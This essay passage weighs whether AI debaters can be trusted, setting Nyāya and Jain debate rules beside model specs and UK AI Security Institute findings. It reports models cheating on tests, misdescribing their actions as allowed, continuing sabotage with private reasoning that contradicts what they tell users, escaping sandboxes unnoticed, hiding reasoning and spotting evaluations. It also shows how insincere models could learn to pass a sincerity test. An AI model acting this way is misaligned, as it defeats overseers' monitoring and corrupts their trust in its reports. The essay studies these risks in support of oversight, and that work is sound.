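AI companies try to give their systems something like good character. Anthropic trains its models on a written "constitution" of principles, partly so that people can see which values shape them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation.

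According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an honest and transparent model tells the truth about its own knowledge, actions and doubts. Such a debater might tell the council about the supper before anyone asked. But if people had told it to argue that the well was to blame, faithfulness to human intent could discourage it from volunteering this.

The Spec also has firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for conflicting instructions, so OpenAI relies on rules as well as character. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He identifies a serious fault in a document meant to teach judgement: the answers to many of its new examples are obvious for several reasons at once, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

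A company can describe the character it wants a model to have without producing it. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and is looking for new ways to train them.

Tests of earlier models suggest that their good behaviour is common but unreliable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden piece of text within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the results for five models, each with 475 runs. The models attempted to cheat in from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). Their attempts included searching the web for answers and attacking systems that weren't the target. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's monitor could have missed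 some cases. In one test that AISI accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation system.

So AISI detected no cheating in most runs. But a debate, like these tests, rewards a successful trick, and a developer may run millions of debates. Even if a debater cheated in only one debate in ten, training would reinforce many tricks if the judge missed them.

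The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models, when asked afterwards, called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases. Even when they admitted the action, they often described it as allowed. They may have been lying or may have honestly misunderstood the rules, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that earlier steps in a task had begun. When Claude Mythos Preview did continue, its private reasoning conflicted with what it told the user 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why the rates differ. Anthropic trains all three models on written principles, so such training evidently doesn't produce the same honesty in every model.

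### Why motives are hard to read

The obvious way to learn why an AI debater chose an argument is to read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. A monitor, often another AI system, can check this text along with the debater's actions. In a December 2026 paper for AISI, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

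According to figures from the report given in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems of about six minutes. A system that can do this much unwritten thinking could also choose a misleading argument without writing down why. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this remains difficult for them over tens of thousands of words.

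Monitoring only a system's actions is even less reliable. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

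Models also notice when people are testing them. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of what a system will do elsewhere. The behaviour may still be sincere, since an honest person might also wonder whether a situation was a test.

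AISI says monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls oversight all the more critical because developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave. A debater's dishonesty may be among the harder kinds of misbehaviour to catch, because leaving out an awkward fact may take almost no reasoning, though inventing a long false proof probably takes a lot.

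### A test for sincerity

Suppose a developer wants to admit only sincere debaters, and 100 of the 1,000 candidates are insincere. A test rejects 80% of the insincere candidates and 10% of the sincere ones.

| | Sincere | Insincere | Insincere share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Pass the test | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Pass if the insincere learn to imitate the sincere | 810 | 90 | 10% |

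At first the test removes four-fifths of the insincere debaters, although more than half of the 170 candidates it rejects are sincere. But if the insincere debaters learn to pass as often as the sincere ones, 10% of those admitted are insincere, the same share as before the test. The developer has then rejected 100 candidates and learned nothing about who is sincere, and may trust the remaining 900 more than before.

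They might learn this without trying. Suppose the developer adjusts and retests each candidate that fails, allowing up to five attempts in all. If insincere candidates stay insincere and have a 20% chance of passing each time, 67% of them will eventually pass, as will nearly all the sincere ones. About 7% of those admitted would then be insincere. Apollo Research (2026) also expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise a test, so the test may be least reliable for the systems that could do the most harm.

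If a Nyāya teacher admitted 830 pupils of whom 20 were insincere, the other 810 could help expose them. An AI developer is more likely to test one system and make thousands of copies, so the 2.4% would be the chance that all the copies are insincere.

Plato's selectors needed thirty years to see how people behaved under temptation. AI developers can put the same system through thousands of temptations in a day, change one detail and try again. But Plato's candidates lived through real wars and held public office, while a model may resist an artificial temptation because it recognises that it is artificial.

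### Limiting partners or judging everyone as a victory-seeker

The Nyāya restriction on partners suits debaters whose motives someone already knows, because cheats could exploit the lenient rules that went with it. A developer who can't tell sincere debaters from cheats may ask an easier question instead, most obviously whether their own company trained the model, much as a Nyāya teacher might have asked which school a stranger belonged to. The results for the three Anthropic models suggest that the answer isn't a good guide to honesty.

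Vādi Devasūri's arrangement for victory-seekers works better when debaters' motives are unknown, because it holds everyone to the same standard of argument and provides judges in case somebody wants to win. Treating a sincere debater as a victory-seeker adds some unnecessary judging, whereas treating a victory-seeker as sincere may result in a false answer that nobody checks. Buhl and colleagues are even more cautious, and assume that every remaining error does the worst possible damage.

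The best objection is that treating debaters as if they want to win may make them want to win. An audience may have this effect on people, and training to win seems to have had it on the critic that was supposed to put the truth first. Training the critic as a separate system might keep its habits from carrying over into the system people use. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that separate systems would take twice as much memory. The extra memory seems worthwhile if the habits do carry over, but the experiments didn't test whether they do.

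The Jain arrangement also relied on learned judges who knew both sides' doctrines, while the judge in an AI debate knows less than the debaters. The arrangement was meant for people who wanted either truth or victory, but an AI debater with a hidden aim may be more like Vācaspati's Brahmin, who debated in order to influence the king's beliefs. Rules that deny victory to cheats do little to deter a debater who would accept defeat if the judge came away believing what the debater wanted. Against such a debater, it helps more to limit what anyone does based on a single debate, as Buhl and colleagues do by confining the system to work where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

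A test for sincerity is still worth using alongside judges, because cutting the share of insincere debaters from 10% to 2.4% would leave the judges with fewer tricks to catch. But judges should not scrutinize a debater less because it passed, since that would give insincere debaters a reason to learn to pass.
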